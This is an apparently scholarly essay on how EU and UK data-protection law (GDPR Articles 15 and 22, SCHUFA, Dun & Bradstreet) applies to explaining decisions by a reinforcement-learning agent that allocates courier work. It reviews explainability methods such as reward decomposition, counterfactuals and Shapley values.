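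The argument for adding the steps together starts from *SCHUFA*, in which the CJEU described a decision as "capable of including a number of acts" that affect a person in many ways. Older European guidance, which the AEPD repeats, also says an effect can be significant if it is prolonged or permanent, as a lasting loss of income would be. Two examples in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), also support this argument. In one, a factory's system predicts a worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift. In the other, an online game profiles children while they play and offers them advantages to keep them playing. A single offer probably does a child little harm, but the ICO regards the game's influence on children's behaviour as likely to be significant.

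There are good arguments against adding steps together. In context, "a number of acts" probably refers to the variety of things that can be a decision, such as a credit score, and not to a sum of acts. Article 22 also ties the effect to the decision itself. Since it is a prohibition, controllers need to know when they are breaking it. If steps accumulate, a cut that looked lawful in week three becomes part of an unlawful decision in week fifteen because of what the agent did later. Repetition alone can't be enough either, or Article 22 would cover every video service. The ICO's draft treats a service's constant recommendations as typically too minor to count.

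The point about legal certainty is weaker for an agent than for a series of unrelated decisions, because the platform trained the agent to maximise a total over many weeks and can simulate the policy to see where the cuts lead. It therefore seems more natural to treat applying one policy to one person over a period as the decision, and the cuts as the way the agent carries it out. No CJEU judgment has adopted that reading. A cautious controller could adapt the ICO's advice to apply the safeguards to everyone if an organisation can't tell whom a type of decision will significantly affect. That advice concerns differences between people, but it also makes sense to apply the safeguards to every step when nobody can predict the steps' combined effect.

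Which law applies can depend on whether a series of actions counts as one decision or many. Britain's more permissive rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. If an agent made twenty weekly cuts starting in December 2025, and each cut is a decision, the old rules would apply to the earlier cuts and the new rules to the later ones. If the cuts form a single decision, a court would have to determine when it was made.

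Couriers in the EU may not have to show that one badly paid job was significant in itself, because the Platform Work Directive's definition of an automated decision-making system expressly mentions the pricing of individual assignments. A customer with a similar complaint against an online shop can rely only on the GDPR.

### An early step that settles a later one

A human often takes the last step. Suppose the agent stops offering jobs to a courier, and a manager later closes all accounts that have been idle for four weeks. Formally, the manager made the decision to close the courier's account.

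In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that a credit score was itself a decision, not just preparation for the bank's decision, because the score played a "determining role" in what the bank decided. That conclusion depended on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, argues that this finding is what made the score a decision.

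For the courier, a court would presumably ask how often the manager keeps open an account that the agent has left idle. If the manager closes 97 of every 100, the agent's earlier step looks decisive. But the figure doesn't prove that, since a manager who studied every file and happened to agree with the agent would close just as many. It would help to know what the manager looked at and whether they had the authority to restore the courier's work.

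Under the ICO's draft, human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough. On that view, if a manager first sees the case in week five, their review does not count as human involvement in the four weeks without work, however careful it is.

The platform could reasonably reply that its case differs from *SCHUFA*, which involved an agency, a bank and an applicant. The Court feared a gap in which the agency owed no explanation and the bank could not give one, whereas a single platform holds all the records itself. But if the closure counts as a human decision and the agent's earlier action only as preparation, Article 15(1)(h) covers neither, and the courier faces the same gap within one company. Extending the "determining role" test to this case therefore seems right, although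 it goes beyond what the Court decided in *SCHUFA*.

SCHUFA's score was an opinion that a bank could ignore, but the agent changed the facts, so the account really was idle when the manager looked at it. That makes the agent's influence harder to notice, and probably stronger.

### Evidence the agent helped to create

The ICO's draft gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags an employee's late arrivals. A manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO treats as a human decision. An agent that assigns work influences the record it later relies on, whereas the clocking-in system had no influence on when the employee arrived.

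Suppose customers complain about 1 in 100 deliveries on daytime routes and 4 in 100 on late routes. Over 50 deliveries, a courier can expect half a complaint on daytime routes and two on late routes for the same conduct. If the agent assigned the late routes and then paused the courier for having two complaints, "two complaints" accurately explains the last step but omits that the agent's earlier assignments helped produce those complaints.

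The platform could defend that short answer. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires it to describe the procedure it applied to the courier's data to reach this result. The result was a pause, and the data were a correct count of complaints. The agent's state contained nothing about routes, so mentioning them would wrongly suggest that the agent used route data.

However, the CJEU read Article 15(1)(h) as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, chiefly so that people can contest the outcome. A courier who knows only the number of complaints can dispute whether they happened, but not whether they are a fair measure of the courier's work. Other provisions offer limited help. Article 15(1)(g) entitles people to any available information about the source of data that the controller did not collect from them, but the controller could comply by answering "customers". British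 law, as quoted in the ICO's January report, treats data as inaccurate if they are ["incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact"](#).

A courier could argue that a bare count of complaints is misleading about their reliability, though a court might answer that the count itself is accurate.

Regulators recognise the underlying problem. The AEPD warns of feedback loops in which an agent stores its own output, relies on it later and amplifies its errors. It also expects human supervisors to understand everything that conditions a decision, which could include how the organisation collected the input data. If a supervisor needs that information to judge the decision, the courier arguably needs it to contest the decision. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs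 influence later inputs. But this design duty doesn't entitle the courier to be told about the loop.

The courier's case is strongest when one agent both assigned the routes and ordered the pause, because the assignments are then earlier steps in the same automated procedure. It is weaker if a human dispatcher chose the routes. Either way, the platform could state where it sent the courier and how often customers complain on those routes. It would not have to prove that late work caused these two complaints, which it may be unable to know.

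### Actions chosen at random

An exploring agent sometimes chooses an action at random. If it pauses a courier with a spotless record, the random draw must be the reason, because the agent otherwise offers such couriers jobs.

A courier with two complaints is harder to answer. If one action in ten is random, the agent pauses such couriers 95% of the time: 90% because pausing scored higher and 5% because the random draw selected it. So one pause in nineteen is a random test, and it looks the same from the outside as the other eighteen. The explanation "With no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" is true of those eighteen but false of the random one, because the same draw would have paused that courier whatever their record. Only a note made at the time can show whether a particular pause was random.

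Whether a random pause counts as a decision is an open question. A platform might argue that it doesn't, because a random draw involves no evaluation of the courier. The ICO's draft describes a decision as an outcome reached after consideration or analysis, and says it involves some evaluation of personal information. Recital 71 of the GDPR also refers to evaluating personal aspects. But it would be odd for couriers to lose their protection because the platform had no reason to pause them. The courier's position is also supported by the text of Article 22, which requires automated processing and includes profiling as only one form of it, and by the court's close attention to effects in *SCHUFA*.

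If Article 22 does apply, the platform needs a legal ground for making the decision automatically, which is a bigger problem than explaining the pause. A contract with a courier seems unlikely to require a week without work for the sake of an experiment. Explicit consent would help only if couriers could refuse freely. Designers can avoid much of this problem by having the agent explore in a simulator, or only with actions that matter little, such as the order in which jobs appear on the screen.

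The explanation would be short: "The system chose this at random to learn from the result, and your record played no part." The risk is that the platform uses a post-hoc method that always produces a reason, which for the nineteenth courier would probably be the complaints.

### Explaining a policy that no longer exists

The GDPR gives a controller one month to answer an access request, and two more if the request is complex. A platform that retrains its agent every night will have replaced the policy about 30 times by the first deadline and 90 times by the second. The explanation must almost certainly cover the version that made the decision, because under *Dun & Bradstreet* the right concerns the procedure "actually applied". Running the courier's data through today's policy would explain that policy's output rather than the decision the courier received.

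It is less certain whether the platform must therefore keep its old policies. Article 15 doesn't mention storing models, and the GDPR bars controllers from keeping personal data longer than necessary. But Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult once the old policy has been deleted. In *Rijkeboer*, a 2009 judgment on the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that the right of access must extend to the past. Rotterdam had kept records of who received a resident's data for only one year, but had kept the data themselves much longer. The Court found that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case concerned records of recipients, so it supports a duty to keep old policies only by analogy.

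The AI Act is more explicit about records. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Article 18 also requires providers to keep, for ten years, technical documentation that identifies the system's version and its relation to earlier ones. For agents that allocate work, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

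Even then, a lawful log might not be enough to explain a pause. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a work-allocation system to record its Q-values or random draws, and documentation may name an old version without including its weights. If a courier asks in the seventh month, the platform may also have deleted the log.

The AEPD recommends considerably more. Controllers could record the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that govern randomness, including the seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws), and then feed these values back in to repeat the decision. The AEPD also suggests version control so that controllers can return to earlier versions. But it warns that detailed logs can turn into surveillance of the people in them, and it wants strict limits on how long controllers keep data. The ICO adds that an agent's record of its decisions would need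 to be readable, verifiable and accurate, and that organisations may need a separate system to monitor the logs.

Where the record stops also matters. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the decision and the action to its effects and the resulting new data. A log that ended with each action would record that the agent assigned late routes, but would not link them to the complaints that followed.

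To check one step of a reinforcement learning agent, the platform needs the state as the agent received it, the version of the policy and any random draw. It should also keep the reward settings used to train that version, since the weights don't record what the agent was trained to achieve. The platform can't reproduce a whole two months this way, because customers would not behave the same way twice. It can use the stored policy to confirm each choice, but must rely on the log for what happened between choices.

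### What a summary of the sequence has to contain

An agent that decides every five minutes whether to offer a courier a job makes 480 decisions in a 40-hour week and 3,840 in eight weeks. Sending the courier all of them would fail the requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet* that an explanation be concise.

An explanation of the last step alone is short enough, and sometimes it is sufficient. If the courier complains only about one pause, and the agent chose it using a record it had not influenced, there may be nothing more to explain. But if the harm built up over weeks, or an earlier step determined the outcome, the last step is only part of the procedure actually applied.

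A workable middle course appears in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance. Organisations should use systems that produce an audit trail of "key decision points" and the factors considered at each, and should understand why the system rejected any alternatives. Someone refused a loan, for example, may need to know what data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. Applied to a courier, and allowing for the problems above, the result might read like this:

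> Over eight weeks, our system reduced your work from about 40 hours a week to none. In the first four weeks, it sent you mainly on late routes, where customers complain four times as often as on day routes. You received two complaints in week four. The system then estimated a 50% chance that giving you more work would lose us a client the following week, so it stopped offering you jobs. If you had received no complaints, it would have kept offering you jobs. In week two, the system gave you no jobs for one shift as a random test, which had nothing to do with your record. We have since retrained the system, so this describes the version we used at the time. No manager reviewed your case until week eight.

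This summary replaces 3,840 log entries with a little over a hundred words. It gives the courier several things to contest, including the choice of routes, the prediction and the late review. No court has approved such a summary, but it comes closer to what the judgment requires than either the log or the last step.

The weakness of a summary is that the platform decides which steps to mention and could leave out embarrassing ones. A fair rule would require the summary to include a step if a different action there would have changed the overall outcome, or if the step altered data that the agent later relied on. An authority or a court could then check the summary against the full log. But the log records only what the agent did, so to apply the rule, the platform also has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

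## Mathematical analysis: explaining an action by its predicted consequences

An agent that acts on Q-values has already estimated the total future reward for each action, including the ones it rejected. For the courier with two complaints, the estimates are 1 for offering jobs and 10 for pausing. These two numbers give the courier nothing to dispute, because each adds together rewards of different kinds and from different weeks. Much of the mathematical work on explaining agents tries to separate these rewards again.

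### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

*Reward decomposition* keeps the different kinds of reward separate. Designers often build a reward by adding up several components. For example, the reward for one well-known agent that played the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) gave their agents each component separately, so the agents learned one Q-value per component.

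The courier agent's reward has three parts. For offering jobs, the income is 10 this week plus an average of 5 next week, and the client loss is half of 24.

| Part of the reward | Offer jobs | Pause | Pause minus offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Complaints | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Client loss | −12 | 0 | +12 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | +9 |

The parts add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This works only if every part is calculated for the same future behaviour. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, broke that condition by calculating each part as if the agent would later pursue that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world containing gold and treasure. On the square next to the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until the game ended and collected neither, because its score for doing so added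 the value of the treasure it could still take to the value of the gold it could still fetch.

Their own version, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state. It then moves each part c towards the target

r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that kind just received. They proved that each part converges to its correct value if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks its learning steps at a suitable rate. The totals converge first, as in ordinary Q-learning. Once they have settled enough to fix the best action in each state, each part only has to measure a policy that no longer changes. The theorem does not cover neural networks, although in the grid world, where the team could calculate the true values, a simple network's parts ended up almost exact.

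### The smallest sufficient reason

A courier can read three numbers, but an explanation of a reward with ten or more parts should show only some of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed the *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. Pausing has one disadvantage, the lost income of 5. The method adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 5. The advantage of 12 on client loss is enough by itself, so the explanation leaves out the saving of 2 on complaints.

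The method then identifies the disadvantages that make those reasons necessary. It adds up the selected advantages except the smallest and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. Here only one advantage was selected, so the sum is 0 and the lost income alone exceeds it. The explanation would be, "We paused you because we expected to lose a client if you worked, and that mattered more than the income from your work."

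This is accurate, but the courier could misread the full table. The two complaints on record are all the agent knew about the courier, and they produced the 12. Yet the courier might conclude that they hardly mattered, because the row labelled "complaints" accounts for only 2 of the 9 points. Reward decomposition describes an action's consequences and doesn't identify the inputs to the decision, so that row shows a penalty that follows from the action, not the complaints on record.

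The parts also depend on the designer's choice of categories. If the designer counted next week's lost income as part of losing the client, client loss would be worth 17 and income −10, with the same total of 9. If the designer split the 24 into four costs of 6, each would be worth 3, and the smallest sufficient explanation would need two of them. The agent would behave identically in all these cases. None of these divisions includes the courier's own lost earnings, but a complete list of the parts would at least let the courier notice the omission.

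The decomposition can also correct the designer's account of an agent. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the penalty for crashing hardly influenced their agents' choices. Shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, determined those choices instead. In this case, they rewarded flying slowly and staying near the landing pad. A platform that had never looked at the parts could make the same mistake in good faith when telling a courier what its system was for.

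### What would have had to differ

Counterfactual explanations start from the data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted them to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time (*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018).

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

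λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ the desired output, x the person's real data and d the distance between the real and altered data. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread and adding the results. This tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the statement short.

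The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a network of 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. With a plain squared distance, the search produced a counterfactual in which one student had an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, another student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test and been white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because counterfactuals describe only some of the facts a decision depends on.

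For the courier, the search is short enough to do by hand. Offering jobs is worth

8 + 10 × (1 − p) − 24p = 18 − 34p

and pausing is worth 10, so the decision flips when p falls below 8/34, or about 0.235. One complaint fewer still leaves p at 0.3, so only a clean record would have changed the outcome. A careless search that allowed fractions would recommend about two-thirds of a complaint.

The threshold supports a second statement: "We would have offered you jobs if we had put the risk of losing the client below 23.5%, but we put it at 50%." This lets the courier challenge the prediction and shows how wrong it would have to be to have changed the outcome. Even if the true risk were 30%, the courier would not have been offered jobs.

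A counterfactual can also vary the agent's aims. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists goals and objectives among the possible causes of an agent's action, along with outside events and social expectations. The courier's agent would have offered jobs if the platform had set the penalty for losing a client below 6 instead of at 24, or if it had included a penalty of more than 9 for the courier's lost week. A search that changes only the courier's data would miss these counterfactuals, which are arguably the most useful for contesting the pause because they concern what the platform chose to value.

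Wachter and colleagues saw it as an advantage that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved". Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, offering only counterfactuals has been a legal risk for any controller, although the court accepted that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough for a credit profile.

### Counterfactuals for agents

Such methods are still rare for agents, as Saulières notes. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents one for agents that play Atari games, where the state is a picture of the screen. Olson and colleagues trained a generator to change the screen as little as possible while making the agent act differently. In a Space Invaders example, removing one enemy changes the action from moving left and shooting to moving right. The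 method uses only the policy network, and they leave the long-term effects of a policy to future work. The example shows a player that the enemy mattered, but not what the agent expected the enemy to do.

In sequential decisions, two states can look alike even when getting from one to the other takes a long time or is impossible. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an altered chess position that closely resembles the real one but that no legal moves can reach from it. Similarly, a record with no complaints differs from the courier's real record by a single number, but a paused courier makes no deliveries and so cannot improve the record by working well. If complaints count as recent for eight weeks, the explanation "with no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" is true, but the courier would have to wait eight weeks to meet that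 condition.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches through sequences of actions. Starting from the present state, it tries the available actions, then the actions that could follow those, and builds a tree of possible futures over 300 rounds. It ranks a state higher if it can be reached in few steps, if the agent would probably take those steps, and if the agent reliably chooses the desired action there. It estimates that reliability from ten simulated runs. Finally, it discards any state in which the agent would not choose the desired action.

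They compared RACCER with *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which groups states by the agent's action and trains a network to translate a state from one group into another. In a grid game about shooting a dragon, that network always produced a counterfactual, but only 58% of its altered states led to the requested action, and 24% broke the rules of the game, for example by adding or removing trees. RACCER's counterfactuals were all valid and realistic, partly by construction, but it found one in only 75% of cases. In 80 of its 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. RACCER's record is clearly better for a legal explanation, because a controller can admit that it found no counterfactual but can't defend a method whose counterfactuals are false about four times in ten.

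The change that matters may also lie several steps back. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents two versions of RACCER. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind changes the actions that led to the present state. Instead of a tree, both use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates.

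If the agent itself assigned the courier to late routes, a rewind can change that assignment. Suppose again that customers complain about 4 in 100 deliveries on late routes and 1 in 100 on daytime routes. After 50 deliveries, a courier has a 13% chance of having no complaints on late routes and a 61% chance on daytime routes. So the platform could say, "If we had given you daytime routes, you would probably have kept your jobs." The explanation needs "probably" because 39% of couriers on daytime routes would have received at least one complaint.

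These searches cover only the agent's actions. In a game, the person asking can often imagine making those moves themselves, but a courier doesn't assign routes. Advance would show the courier what the platform could do next, which is of little practical use to them. Rewind seems better suited to a legal claim because it can show the controller's own part in the result.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations and 38 state features, in which an agent prevents shortages by moving up to ten bikes at a time. For 100 selected states, each method found a counterfactual 99% of the time. All three versions of RACCER kept within the stations' capacity, but 18% of the counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL did not. The original RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation, Rewind 71 and Advance 35. All three are fast enough, since the law allows a month.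 But the test accepted any different action, so moving nine bikes instead of ten would have counted. Gajcin (2025) acknowledges in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the methods work less well when an agent has many actions to choose from.

### When the consequences arrive

Another way to explain why an agent chose one action over another is to compare their predicted consequences. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets a user propose an alternative, such as going right until the wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the proposed actions so that the agent follows the proposal. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the starting state, and the agent returns to its usual behaviour. The method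 simulates both the agent's usual course and the proposed one, then translates the results into concepts the designers defined in advance, such as "in a trap". The explanation lists what happens under one course and not the other.

The method needs a model of how the world responds to actions, and it can describe only the most likely course of events. The second limitation would be a serious problem for a courier with one complaint. If the agent offers this courier jobs, the client stays with a probability of 70%, so the most likely result is a reward of 8 followed by 10. Pausing the courier gives 0 followed by 10. The explanation would make the pause look senseless because it leaves out the reason for pausing, which is the 30% chance of losing the client.

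Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the same criticism in general terms and average over all possible futures instead. For a chosen outcome o, they define the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s as

O_h(s, a) = E[outcome at step h, given s and a, if the agent then follows its policy]

If the outcome is an event, such as losing a client, O_h is simply its probability at that step. If it is the reward, the discounted values add up to the Q-value:

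Q(s, a) = O_0 + γO_1 + γ²O_2 + …

Ruggeri and colleagues' program learns the expected discounted total of outcomes over one step, two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and removing the discount gives the expected outcome at each step. The program can learn from exploratory data, so it can also predict the outcomes of actions the policy would not choose. They proved that the totals converge to the correct values when the program stores them in a table.

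Splitting the courier's figures by week as well as by kind of reward gives the advantage of pausing over offering jobs in more detail:

| Part of the reward | This week | Next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| Complaints | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Client loss | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Total | −8 | +17 | +9 |

The income figure of −5 is the sum of a loss of 10 now and a gain of 5 next week. The courier can see that the whole case for the pause depends on a forecast about next week.

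In Ruggeri and colleagues' test, a simulated taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and each move had a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the policy would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish by about step 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18 or later. Someone shown only the two Q-values could not have told that having one less unit of fuel changed the plan.

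### What a behaviour contributes

A courier who lost work over two months may care more about the agent's habits than about any one action. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study agents that balance two objectives according to weights set by the user. They cut recorded trajectories into pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces into clusters. They then train one imitation of the agent on all the pieces, and one more for each cluster with that cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster makes the imitation do better on one objective and worse on the other, the behaviour in that cluster probably helped to set the balance.

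For a simulated running robot with speed and energy saving weighted equally, leaving out one cluster raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. Video of the cluster showed short, slow hops, which is consistent with these changes. Leaving out a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect.

This evidence goes beyond description because it comes from an intervention, but the intervention was on imitations of the agent. Even the imitation trained on all the pieces scored 10% lower than the real agent on speed and, in a swimming task, 36% higher on distance. The results are also reported without margins of error, so chance differences between training runs may explain the smaller shifts. On a delivery platform, an auditor might use TREX to show that a habit of giving certain couriers late routes raises income while reducing client retention,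 but TREX could not explain why the agent paused a particular courier.

### Errors, and agents that ignore their Q-values

An explanation can be correct even when the agent's prediction was wrong. If the agent put the risk of losing the client at 50% and the true figure was 20%, "we estimated a 50% risk" still correctly explains the decision, and the courier has strong grounds for contesting that decision.

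The parts of a Q-value can also be wrong even when their total is right. Juozapaitis and colleagues found an agent that predicted positive values for rewards that could only be penalties, and traced the error to Adam, the standard program that adjusted the agent's weights. Small errors matter most in close cases. For a courier with one complaint, pausing gains 7.2 on client loss and 2 on complaints, and loses 7 in income. The gain on client loss is just enough to outweigh the lost income on its own. If the network's estimate of that gain were 6.9, the agent would still pause the courier, but the smallest sufficient explanation would need both gains.

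When a second model makes the predictions, as in temporal policy decomposition, its errors become errors in the explanation, because the agent never used those predictions. Ruggeri and colleagues report average errors of about two percentage points or less and call the explanations reliable. But for actions the policy had not chosen, the largest error in the probability of a passenger drop-off averaged 0.44 over ten runs, and the largest error for movement averaged 0.78. Those rejected actions are the ones a courier asks about, and a low average error doesn't help a courier whose own explanation contains a large one.

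Some agents don't use Q-values when they act. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), which proposes predicting an agent's next rewards one by one, notes that a Deep Q-Network uses its value estimates to choose actions. Two other common designs, PPO and TD3, use them only as a critic, which guides the training of a separate policy network. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to split a critic's estimates into parts, which helps developers find faults. After training, though, the platform could delete the critic without changing any decisions. The parts then indicate what shaped the policy, but presenting them as the procedure "actually applied" to the courier would overstate their role. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they need only the agent's choices.

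### Against the five-part test

| Method | 1. Names the data | 2. Real procedure | 3. Concise | 4. Helps to contest | 5. Complex systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | No | Yes, if the agent acts on these Q-values | Yes, with the smallest sufficient set | The forecast and the platform's priorities | Needs separate rewards, and no proof covers networks |
| Counterfactuals | Only the data they change | No, only a point where the decision flips | Yes | The facts they mention | Work with any policy, but RACCER needs a simulator |
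| Expected outcomes | No | Partly, since a second model may supply the forecasts | Yes, for a few outcomes | What the platform expects, and when | Large errors possible for rejected actions |
| TREX | No | No, it compares imitations | For auditors | Not an individual decision | Needs another training run for each behaviour |

No single method meets all of the first four requirements, but reward decomposition and a counterfactual each supply the main thing the other lacks. A combined explanation for the courier would read: "Our system used your two recent complaints to estimate a 50% risk of losing a client if you worked. It gave that loss more weight than the income from your work. With no recent complaints, you would have received jobs." For an agent this small, anyone can check every clause by arithmetic.

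If an agent runs on a neural network, the platform has to prepare for explanations when it trains the agent. Keeping the rewards separate from the start takes little extra work, since the designer had to write them down anyway. If the platform trained the agent on a single combined reward, it can still estimate the separate predictions later by evaluating the finished policy, but these are a second model's forecasts instead of the figures the agent used. Under the fifth requirement, the platform bears the consequences of that design choice.

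## Theorems and intervention tests on which inputs mattered

Reward decomposition can show the courier what the agent expected to happen, but not which facts about the courier led to that expectation. *Feature attribution* is meant to identify those facts by scoring how much each input contributed to an output. Correct scores would identify the data the system used, which an explanation has to name. Researchers have checked such scores by proving what anyone can conclude from them, and by altering the inputs or the network to see whether the scores change as they should.

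### Blurring one patch at a time

When an agent's state is a picture of the screen, every pixel is an input. A *saliency map* colours the screen according to how much each region mattered. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games. Their method starts with one frame of 80 by 80 pixels and works as follows:

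1. Run the network on the frame and record its score for each action. The network later converts these scores into probabilities.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, most strongly at its centre. If the patch contains the ball, the ball's position becomes uncertain.
3. Run the network again and calculate S = ½ × (the sum of the squared changes in the action scores).
4. Restore the frame, move five pixels along and repeat, which gives 256 patches in all.
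5. Enlarge the grid of results to the size of the screen and colour it, with the strongest colour where S is highest.

Greydanus and colleagues blurred the patches because a grey square would add new edges and colour. They made a second map the same way for the network's value estimate.

The maps changed the researchers' view of an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple tennis game, more than 95% of the time. After watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost dark around the ball, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. That is plausible, but the ball's earlier positions may still have influenced the move, because the network carries a memory from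 frame to frame and the method blurs only the current frame.

S can also be large for a patch that has no effect on the decision. The network converts scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an agent scores one action at 1.2 and the other at 1.0. If blurring one patch raises both scores by 3, S is 9, but the agent acts exactly as before. If blurring another patch lowers the higher score and raises the lower one by 0.5 each, S is only 0.25, but the agent switches actions. The map would highlight the first patch more than the second.

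The same method works on a courier's record if the program replaces one input at a time with a typical value instead of blurring it. But testing inputs one at a time can miss those that work together. If either of two facts is enough to cause a pause, replacing only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* deal with this problem by testing inputs in every combination. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change they cause on joining. Since this depends on who joined earlier, a player's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

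φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Here v is the result a given group achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority, so whichever party joins second decides the vote. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

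Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The values add up to the whole result. Players who always make the same difference get the same value, and a player who never makes a difference gets 0. If two games are added together, each player's values are added too. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and an input that has not joined is treated as unknown.

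### Three things to explain about an agent

For an agent, v could be defined in several ways. Earlier studies used SHAP, a program for estimating Shapley values, mostly on an agent's policy and sometimes on its value function. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that Shapley values for a value function explain neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance. In one of their grid worlds, the best move is always north, so the agent doesn't need to know where it is. But the value function predicts a return of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. In the lower row, the agent's vertical position therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although knowing it changes neither what the agent does nor the return it gets.

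Their 2025 paper distinguishes three things that Shapley values can explain: the agent's *behaviour* (the probability that it takes an action), its *outcomes* (the return it actually earns) and *predictions* of that return. In the paper's example, a self-driving car passes two road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The first points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for arriving. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map.

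| What the values explain | First sign: arrow, distance | Second sign: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome: the return earned | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction: the return forecast | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The first sign influences which way the car turns but not how well the car does. It lowers the forecast, because it means that the car is still far away. A courier given one of these rows without being told which it was could easily misread it. The row about behaviour comes closest to what the law requires, because the courier wants to know why the agent chose to pause them. The row about outcomes would measure success by the platform's rewards, which leave out the courier's lost pay.

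A more serious problem in the table is that the distance gets half the credit for the car's behaviour, although the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. This happens because Beechey and colleagues fill in an unknown input from the situations the agent meets. On this route, "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow, so anyone who knows the distance also knows the turn. If couriers on late shifts nearly always have complaints, this method could credit the shift for a pause, and the platform would then name data its policy never used.

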